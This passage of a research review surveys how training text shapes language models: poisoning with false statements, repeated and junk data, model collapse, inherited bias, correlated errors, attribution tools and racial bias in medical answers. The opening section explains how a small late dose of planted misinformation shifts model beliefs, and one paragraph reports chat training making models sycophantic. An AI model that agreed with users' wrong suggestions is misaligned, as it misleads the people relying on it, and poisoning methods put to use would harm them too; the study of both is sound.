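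A small amount of false text can have a large effect on a model if it comes late in training and makes up most of the text about a subject. When the text contained only false statements, the models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens. Developers who regularly update a model with recent web text create similar conditions for any subject on which the new pages are mostly wrong.

The measured effect also depends on the question. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favored the false one in 96% to 100% of cases. The models were then used in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, based on a model's answers to seven questions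 about whether the capital was in a given group of four. The program picked the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true statements.

Counting only the games in which the program chose the false city understates the damage. With Google's Gemma 2, the share of those games rose from 3.1% to 13.4%, while the program's overall accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%. Some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, and together they often pointed to a third city.

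Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers put 100 passages from such posts, about 4,500 tokens, into 256,000 tokens of further training. Of the resulting models' 36 answers about the fires, 15 included a claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

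Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the false number, 183, so an auditor who searched only for that number would miss more than half of the false accounts. In a follow-up, passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers. Passages with the wrong number and the correct legal wording led to no such claims.

The experiments also show why a poisoned model should be compared with a control. Qwen3.5 scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU after training on false statements about capitals, but most of that loss came from the extra training itself. A copy trained on true statements lost almost as much, and the remaining difference of 0.3 points could be chance.

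### Repeated text

Repetition exposes a model to a false page more often, but it can also do harm when the page is accurate. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) studied this harm with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error on new text from its size and the amount of training data. Reading the same billion tokens four times may be worth less to a model than reading four billion different ones.

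*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) tests that guess by comparing the formula's predictions with real training runs. The models did worse than predicted, and the gap grew faster than the number of repetitions. It was also wider for smaller collections of text. Doubling a model's size while keeping the same text more than doubled the gap, probably because a larger model has more room to memorise passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones.

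The models still learned something from repeated tokens, so developers can reasonably repeat their best sources, accepting some memorisation in return for a better mix of text. A content farm's template or a widely copied piece of wrong advice causes the same memorisation without improving the mix.

### Training on junk posts

Text can also harm a model without making false claims. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four existing chat models on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition, based on popularity, covered posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had over 100 tokens and none of these interactions. For the second definition, based on content, a language model picked out posts with superficial subjects or attention-seeking language.

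The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that it answered step by step, and RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts. Before the training, the model scored 77.2 on ARC-Challenge and 93.9 on RULER.

| Share of junk | Science, by popularity | Long texts, by popularity | Science, by content | Long texts, by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
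| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Mixtures with 20% junk did almost no harm under either definition of junk. Under the content definition, even 80% junk did little harm, so having better text in the remaining fifth was enough to prevent most of the loss. Web corpora are much more varied than any of these mixtures, and the result gives little reason to expect a modest amount of trivial text to weaken a model's reasoning.

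The fall at 100% junk is large for so little text. The junk, as defined by popularity, came to about 1.2 million tokens, roughly as much as the false vaccine articles in the experiment by Alber and colleagues. But here the extra training used only junk and came after the model's original training was complete.

Part of the effect may come from the length of the posts. A model just trained on texts of under 30 tokens could easily get worse at long documents and long chains of reasoning, and the most common new error was skipping steps. Xing and colleagues report, though, that popularity predicted the decline better than length did. They also gave the models personality questionnaires, but the results were erratic. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the unpopular, longer posts alone, so junk can't have been the only cause of such changes.

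### Model collapse

Machine-generated text raises a different concern about quantity, because later models train on it. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can result from doing this over several generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues, who popularised the idea, explained it with a normal distribution, or Gaussian, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights.

Suppose a statistician measures *n* = 100 people, calculates the mean and variance of their heights, and draws 100 artificial heights from the bell curve with those values. She then throws away the real measurements, fits a new curve to the artificial ones, and repeats the process. The variance she calculates each time is

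(1/*n*) Σ (*x* − sample mean)²

On average, this is slightly smaller than the variance of the curve that produced the heights, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. The sample mean lies in the middle of its own sample, so the heights are a little closer to it than to the true mean. If σ² is the original variance, the average after *T* rounds is

σ² (1 − 1/*n*)^*T*

With 100 heights per round, 90% of the variance is left after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and under 1% after 500. With 1,000 heights, 61% is left after 500 rounds, so larger samples slow the decline but don't stop it. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the average variance across runs constant, but the variance still drifts towards zero in a typical run.

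Very tall and very short people disappear from the samples first. If a sample happens to include nobody over two metres, the next curve will show such heights as rarer, and later samples will be even less likely to include them. In text, the equivalents are rare diseases, minority dialects and unusual opinions.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even a 1% share of real data changes the outcome. If the statistician replaces one of the 100 artificial heights in each round with a new real measurement, the average variance levels off at about two-thirds of its original value.

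### Adding new text to old text

The statistician's mistake was throwing away the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not happen if each generation of models trains on all the earlier text, real and artificial, as well as the new text.

The mean height shows why. Suppose the variance is known and only the mean has to be estimated. The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/*n*, which can serve as one unit. If each artificial sample replaces the last, every round adds another unit of error, so the second estimate has twice the error variance of the first and the hundredth has 100 times as much. If the samples accumulate, the new sample in round *t* is only 1/*t* of the pool, and the error variance it adds is only 1/*t*² of a unit. The total is

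1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, a limit that gave *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title.

| Round | Error variance, samples replaced | Error variance, samples accumulated | Real share of accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1% |

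*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that collapse persists in any mixture unless the artificial share shrinks to zero. It also finds that larger models are generally harmed more when the artificial text differs significantly from real text. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that much of the disagreement is about definitions. In the table, accumulation stops the error from growing without limit but leaves it 64% higher than with the original real data. This avoids collapse if the term means that models get steadily worse, but not if it means that they do worse than models trained on real data alone.

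*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on artificial data, and that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. It also lists accumulating real data among the remedies.

Building web corpora is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it, because developers can keep using human-written pages from before ChatGPT. Current estimates also put the share of human-written text much higher than in the last rows of the table. A runaway collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep their old data, although text on rare subjects could still become less varied. The old data also doesn't cover events after 2022.

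Keeping old text in the corpus does not correct errors in the new text. In the mathematics of model collapse, artificial samples differ from real ones only by chance, but a content farm can publish the same wrong answer on thousands of pages. Those pages increase that answer's share of the text on the subject, even if the corpus as a whole stays as varied as before.

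## What later training and retrieval correct or leave in place

Before a parent can ask a chatbot about infant sleep, developers and deployers usually adapt the base model in some of these ways:

| Step | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | The weights, using requests paired with good answers | Thousands of questions answered by people or other models |
| Preference training | The weights, using pairs of answers with the better one marked | A clear answer preferred to a rambling one |
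| Fine-tuning on domain data | The weights, using text from one field | A hospital's own guidelines |
| Retrieval | Only the prompt | A health service's page on infant sleep |

Each step can weaken an error the model learned from the web, leave it alone or add a new one.

### The inheritance claim

In *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) gave a name and a formula to the warning by Bommasani and colleagues that adapted systems can inherit a foundation model's flaws:

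CI = *g*(*D*_down, *f*(*D*_up, *M*, *A*_up), *A*_down)

Here *f* is the pretrained model, which depends on the pretraining data *D*_up, the model's design *M* and the training method *A*_up. The harm *g* depends on that model and on the data *D*_down and method *A*_down used to adapt it.

The formula includes both stages as factors but does not specify how much each contributes. The paper argues for this claim with examples but does not test it. In one example, a student asked an AI tool to make her headshot more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. This shows that the product is biased, but the bias could have entered at any stage.

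### A test on fine-tuned models

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues changed the bias of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, before fine-tuning and measured it again afterwards to separate the effects of the two stages. They used two tasks. In one, the model read online biographies with the pronouns removed and chose each person's occupation from 28 options. In the other, it flagged toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

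Reducing bias in the pretrained model made little difference to bias after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still recognised surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she", however strongly the researchers applied a debiasing method. Even a copy of RoBERTa with no pretraining showed similar gaps between occupations after fine-tuning.

They then used a regression to compare the two possible sources. In simplified form, for each occupation:

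log(recognition rate for "she" ÷ rate for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × pretrained bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data

The fine-tuning data had a much larger effect. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while removing as much pretrained bias as the debiasing method had removed for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The gap was narrower for toxic comments. One standard deviation more negative sentiment towards a group in the pretrained model was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% more for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

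A deployer can't necessarily fix a pretrained model's bias by rebalancing its own data. When Steed and colleagues evened out the pronouns in each occupation, the pretrained model's gender gaps stayed almost the same. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity group changed the pattern of false alarms only in the model without pretraining. The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because people often use the word as an insult in web text.

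The occupation test also favoured fine-tuning. It had more than 400,000 biographies, and the model without pretraining reached 80% accuracy, compared with 86% for the pretrained one. A model could therefore learn most of the task from the fine-tuning data alone, which would not be true of a chatbot that answers open questions about babies.

Debiasing a model before fine-tuning can work with a method other than editing its representations of words, which is mostly what Steed and colleagues did. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports success with an extra round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias, followed by ordinary fine-tuning for the final task.

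### Models adapted by prompting

Many deployers only prompt a model and never fine-tune it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether a model's biases persist when it is adapted only by prompting. They used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people named by occupation, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this both by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations and by prompting the model with a multiple-choice question.

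The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. Each model still treated the same occupations as male after prompting as it had before. In a separate test, the correlations were lower for some other traits, at 0.69 or higher for religion and 0.42 or higher for nationality.

The correlation can be high even when the bias shrinks. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22% to 10%. Several prompts designed to reduce bias also helped in some cases, but none worked consistently across models and tasks.

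These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still relies mostly on what it has already learned, whereas fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies can overwrite much of that.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, followed one bias from a corpus to a chat model. They used OLMo 7B, an open model with a public corpus, Dolma. For 220 occupations, they counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation, then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million texts about the same occupations. The table shows how far the split between men and women was from 50:50, in percentage points:

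| Occupations | Corpus | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 31 | 38 | 1 | 20 |
| Construction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| All 220 | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |

The corpus favoured men in all but 28 of the occupations, and the base model exaggerated this imbalance. Later training overcorrected it, leaving the final model as far from an even split as the corpus but with women over-represented in most occupations. Part of the stereotype remained, because jobs traditionally held by men, such as manual work, gained fewer women than other jobs.

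The later training data are a likely explanation for the change. The instruction data still favoured men, by 61% to 39%, but were more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, the rejected answers were more skewed towards men than the accepted ones, so learning to avoid them would push the model towards women. Some of the change may also come from the test, because the base model completed unfinished sentences while the other two models answered questions.

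A later study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. The tests used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and measured how often a model gave the stereotype the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

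The researchers also blurred the words that named a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the model's original activations at one place at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. Activations copied from a base model restored the preference in its chat version about as well as the chat version's own. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the neurons tied to social bias in Olmo 3 changed very little over eight stages of later training.

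Thaler and colleagues looked at what a model writes, while Yahia and colleagues looked at which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability. Later training can change what a model writes without removing the associations behind those probabilities. The dialect tests by Hofmann and colleagues showed a similar split between overt and covert prejudice. A model used to score or rank text may therefore show a bias that does not appear in its chat answers.

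### Biases that appear after pretraining

Later training can also bring out biases that are barely visible in the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. If the instruction data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have shown similar biases.

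Models that shared a base model were more alike than models that shared instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in their corpora, so the experiment suggests that the base model was the main influence, but not necessarily because of its web text.

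Later training appears to have added political bias rather than removed it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave base and chat versions of seven models invented disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their developer's home region, although with so few models this could be chance. The base models might also have had preferences that the forced choice didn't reveal.

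Agreeing with the user is another bias that comes mainly from later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never change an answer to match a cue such as the user's suggestion. Later training strengthened the internal direction linked to following such cues three- to fivefold. If a parent writes "I think the stomach is safer, isn't it?" and the chatbot agrees, the cause may be this training rather than the forum posts in the corpus.

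### Fine-tuning on facts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on expert-checked documents is the best way to make a model more truthful. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia text or on text that the model itself had generated, covering biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. They also tried removing doubtful claims from the training text, either by checking each claim against Wikipedia or by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

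The table shows the percentage of claims about new medical terms that Wikipedia supported:

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Human-written | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Human-written, filtered by the probe | 64.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Model-written, not filtered for truth | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |
| Model-written, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
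| Model-written, filtered by the probe | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

Training on model-written text that the probe had filtered for truth worked better than training on accurate human-written text in all nine combinations of model and domain. Without a filter for truth, model-written text worked better in only six of the nine, and it did worse in two of the three medical tests.

A likely reason is that an expert's document contains facts the model never learned in pretraining. Training on those facts can teach the model to produce specific details whether or not it has learned anything about the subject. The model's own text, once filtered, contains only facts it has already learned.

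Part of the gain over the original models comes from shorter answers. Mistral made about 66 claims per medical answer before fine-tuning and about nine after training on the human-written text. The comparisons between kinds of training text are fairer, because the researchers limited the number of claims in each.

The probe is also risky to use as a filter on subjects where the model has learned something false. If pretraining taught the model that babies should sleep on their stomachs, the probe could keep that claim and discard a new guideline that contradicts it. The researchers gave the probe some outside reference by training it on claims checked against Wikipedia, but it still scores each new claim from the model's own activations.

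### What retrieval can override

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it should work best when the retrieved page answers the question. The sentences that Sivakumar and colleagues used offer indirect evidence for this. In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either person, and in the other half only one reading was possible. The models relied on stereotypes much less on the clear sentences. When prompted without examples, the larger Llama 3 model had an average bias of 17% on the ambiguous sentences and 3% on the clear ones, while Falcon 40B had 45% and 11%.

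If retrieved documents work the same way, a current page on infant sleep should correct most wrong answers about sleeping position. Retrieval would help less with judgements that can't be looked up, such as which of two job applicants seems more capable. Examples in the prompt that contradict a stereotype may not remove the bias either. Sivakumar and colleagues included up to 100 examples and varied how stereotypical they were. This sometimes reduced the bias, but its pattern across occupations barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.90. Retrieval can also introduce an error that the weights did not contain, as with Google's answer about eating rocks.

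### Why different products fail on the same cases

A second opinion from another chatbot is less useful if the two share a model, because they tend to make the same errors. If each chatbot is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

P(both wrong) = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

If each is wrong on 5% of questions and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%. This rises to 2.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5% if the correlation is 1.

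Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
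| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. The closest case to two products built on one model was a pair of Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Meta appears to have built one of them by adding vision to a model like the other.

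More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures. Shared web text could explain this, but so could the test questions. Strong models may miss only the hardest questions, where one wrong option is especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake.

Shared errors also weaken automatic checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked as correct mistakes that it would have made too. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some may have been unsuitable.

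*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. But some of this correlation comes from how the paper measures error. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have identical errors without sharing any data.

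### Tracing a failure to the corpus

Agreement between models can't show that a particular error came from pretraining data. If the corpus is open, researchers can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that links a model's output to matching passages among trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
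2. Starting from each word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't break up a word.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so a lookup in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes only about 44 comparisons. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the tool found passages such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

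A match shows that the text was in the corpus, not that it caused the answer. A page that quotes the advice about stomach sleeping to refute it would match as well as the original forum post. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code left only short matches, which many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

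Influence functions estimate cause more directly. They approximate how a model's output would change if one training document were missing, without retraining the model. For an answer *a* and a document *z*, the change in the penalty on *a* is approximately

Δ = (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the training penalty and *n* is the number of documents. The gradient ∇*L* shows how the penalty changes with each weight, and *H* measures how sharply the average penalty curves around the trained weights. If *a* is the advice to use the stomach, a large positive Δ means that removing *z* would make this advice less likely. For a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3, an *H* of 4 and 1,000 documents, Δ is 2 × 3 ÷ 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0015.

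For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Copies are also a problem, because if thirty sites repeat the false reply, each copy may have little influence on its own even though removing all thirty would change the answer.

Testing an attribution method requires cases with a known source. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a faster method, tests it on a model fine-tuned on a set of abstracts. The benchmark uses facts the model can state only after fine-tuning and checks whether the method can identify the abstracts that contain each fact.

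The strongest evidence comes from changing the corpus and retraining the model with everything else the same. The experiments with planted medical misinformation did this by adding text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought gender bias closer to neutral on two benchmarks but moved race bias in opposite directions on the same two. Keeping only the top tenth of pages ranked by a quality classifier raised the stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

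Retraining also needs to be repeated, because two models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds will differ. Across ten seeds of a smaller model, Yahia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.21 points on the same benchmark. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.21, or about 1.7 points. If the larger models vary about as much, the fall of 1.85 points could easily be due to chance, but the rise of 3.7 points probably is not.

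### What is possible when the corpus is secret

Most of these methods need the corpus, and some need the weights as well:

| Method | Open corpus and weights | Open weights, secret corpus | Commercial model with both secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for matching text | Yes | Only in a similar open corpus | Only in a similar open corpus |
| Influence functions | Approximately | No | No |
| Retraining on a changed corpus | Yes, usually with small models | No | No |
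| Comparing base and chat versions | Yes | If the developer releases both | Rarely |
| Repeating a question without retrieval | Yes | Yes | If the product allows it |

With open weights, outsiders can often identify the training stage at which a bias appeared, as Bladon and Bent did, but not the pages responsible. They can also fine-tune the base model on different instruction data, as Itzhak and colleagues did. Finding a model's false claim in Common Crawl makes it plausible that the model learned it from the web, but the developer may have removed those pages before training with an undisclosed filter.

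If a hospital's commercial chatbot still gives wrong advice on infant sleep with retrieval turned off, the hospital can conclude that the documents it supplied are not the only cause. It can't tell whether the advice came from pretraining or later training. The developer would have to investigate that, since it has the corpus and every version of the model.

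## Effects in health care

Most researchers who test medical uses of AI can show that a model makes a mistake but not that web text caused it. Researchers can show the cause only in experiments where they choose the training text themselves, as Alber and colleagues did with false articles about vaccines.

### The kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the first widely used equation, from 1999, also included race. Its developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, which the article calls a misconception without evidence. A version without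 race followed in 2021.

The 2009 version of the equation multiplied its estimate of kidney function by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If the rest of the equation gives 18, a white patient qualifies, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result gets 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and does not. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that when the hospital group Mass General Brigham dropped the adjustment, one in three of its Black patients moved to a different category.

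For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, and two physicians reviewed every answer. When asked how to estimate kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes still included race, although the question did not mention it, and some answers repeated the claim that Black people have more muscle. On lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only if the question mentioned race. All four described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that do not exist. But all four correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains, and GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds every time.

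Outdated training text could explain this pattern, because papers and textbooks had repeated the kidney equation for two decades and the correction was only two years old. But Omiye and colleagues examined only the models' answers. They suggest that human feedback may have corrected some well-known falsehoods, and note that the companies' secrecy makes it impossible to know why a model gets one question right and another wrong.

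Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 later did better on some of the same nine questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that the model's answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race contradicted the questions' false premises, but that other answers still showed some of the problems Omiye and colleagues had found.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the kidney adjustment instead of asking about it. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each one's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the official one to the answers:

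log GFR = (terms for creatinine, age and sex) + log ε × Black

"Black" is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a white one, so ε is the multiplier that the model applied in practice.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 equation | none | 92.7 |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
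| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4's multiplier is so close to the discredited one that the model very probably learned it from text containing the old equation, but the experiment can't prove this because it used only the models' output. Claude's multiplier was larger than the old equation's. GPT-4 also overestimated kidney function in general. Its average estimate was 20% above the current equation's, and a 15% adjustment for half of the patients would explain less than half of that gap.

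The newest model in the table dates from October 2024, so these figures describe an earlier generation. The same method also gave a favourable result. Han and colleagues asked the models about the risk of heart disease, fitted a formula to their answers and applied it to 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The formula based on GPT-4 ranked the risks of any two people in the right order 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a standard American risk calculator. Part of the advantage probably comes from the formula's 20 risk factors, since versions with fewer did worse.

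### Imaginary patients and real recommendations

The patient cases that Hansen and colleagues compared with RedPajama came from a study of GPT-4. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had the model describe typical patients for each of 18 conditions, as a teacher might when preparing a class. Women made up 97% of the patients it described with rheumatoid arthritis, compared with about 66% of real patients. The study also tested the model's diagnoses, treatment plans and judgements of patients.

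GPT-4's treatment plans varied in their recommendations for referrals and scans by race and gender, even when the rest of the case was identical. According to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups. The 11 studies of racial bias in the review had mixed results. One found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups.

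Models that reason step by step before answering did not describe patients more realistically. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the first part of the study with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generating 36,000 cases. They counted a condition as misrepresented if any group's share was more than 20 percentage points from the real one:

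| Model | Misrepresented by race | Misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so differences in the prompts could explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in a sample of 20 cases points to a possible cause. The model described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a patient from that group, without considering actual percentages. A true statement about prevalence can therefore produce a badly skewed set of patients. If a disease is somewhat more common in women, a model asked for one typical patient can reasonably describe a woman, but if it does so a thousand times, the set will include no men with the disease.

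This evidence doesn't trace the bias to particular text. It also doesn't show that a model that invents patients with a skewed sex ratio will treat real patients badly, because a real patient's record usually states their sex.

### An experiment with curated medical text

One obvious remedy for the problems with web text is to train models on medical literature instead. The opioid experiment in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* tests this idea most directly. Its healthcare corpus, HC4, comes mostly from research papers and their abstracts. Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do, make up only about 0.03% of it. The researchers trained small models of three designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral) on HC4 and on equally large samples of SlimPajama and FineWeb. The nine resulting models let them compare corpora while keeping the design and the amount of text the same.

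To test for bias, they took exam cases about patients in pain, cut each one off after the pain was mentioned and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They made versions that named one of seven ethnic groups and a control version that named none. For each drug, they calculated

ratio = P(drug | group named) ÷ P(drug | no group named)

If the probability of "morphine" is 0.6% for an Asian patient and 0.5% in the control, the ratio is 1.2. The researchers took the median ratio over 72 cases and checked whether the difference was statistically significant. A model's score for a group is the number of drugs that became more likely minus the number that became less likely. With nine opioids, it can range from −9 to +9. The table shows part of the results:

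| Group named | Llama, HC4 | Llama, SlimPajama | GPT-2, HC4 | GPT-2, SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | +9 | +6 | −3 | −1 |
| Asian | +4 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| Black | +7 | 0 | +2 | −7 |
| Hispanic | +7 | +5 | −2 | 0 |
| White | +3 | −3 | +4 | −7 |

Of the three corpora, the medical one, HC4, produced the strongest tendency to raise the probability of pain medication when a prompt named an ethnic group. Models trained on it also tended to make opioids less likely for elderly patients and more likely for children. Yet on a general test of how positively models write about people, the HC4 models looked better than the others, with no significant shift for either gender. A hospital that used only the general test to choose among these models could pick one with a larger bias in prescribing.

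The scores count drugs and ignore the size of each change, so a drug that became 2% more likely counts as much as one that became twice as likely. They also compare each group with a patient of unstated ethnicity rather than with white patients. The Llama model trained on HC4 made opioids more likely for every group in the table, so some of the effect may come from mentioning any ethnicity. Case reports that state a patient's ethnicity may be more detailed and name more drugs.

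The HC4 models also departed from past practice in American hospitals, where Black patients have often received too little pain relief. The models tended to make opioids more likely for these patients. It is unclear which training documents caused this.

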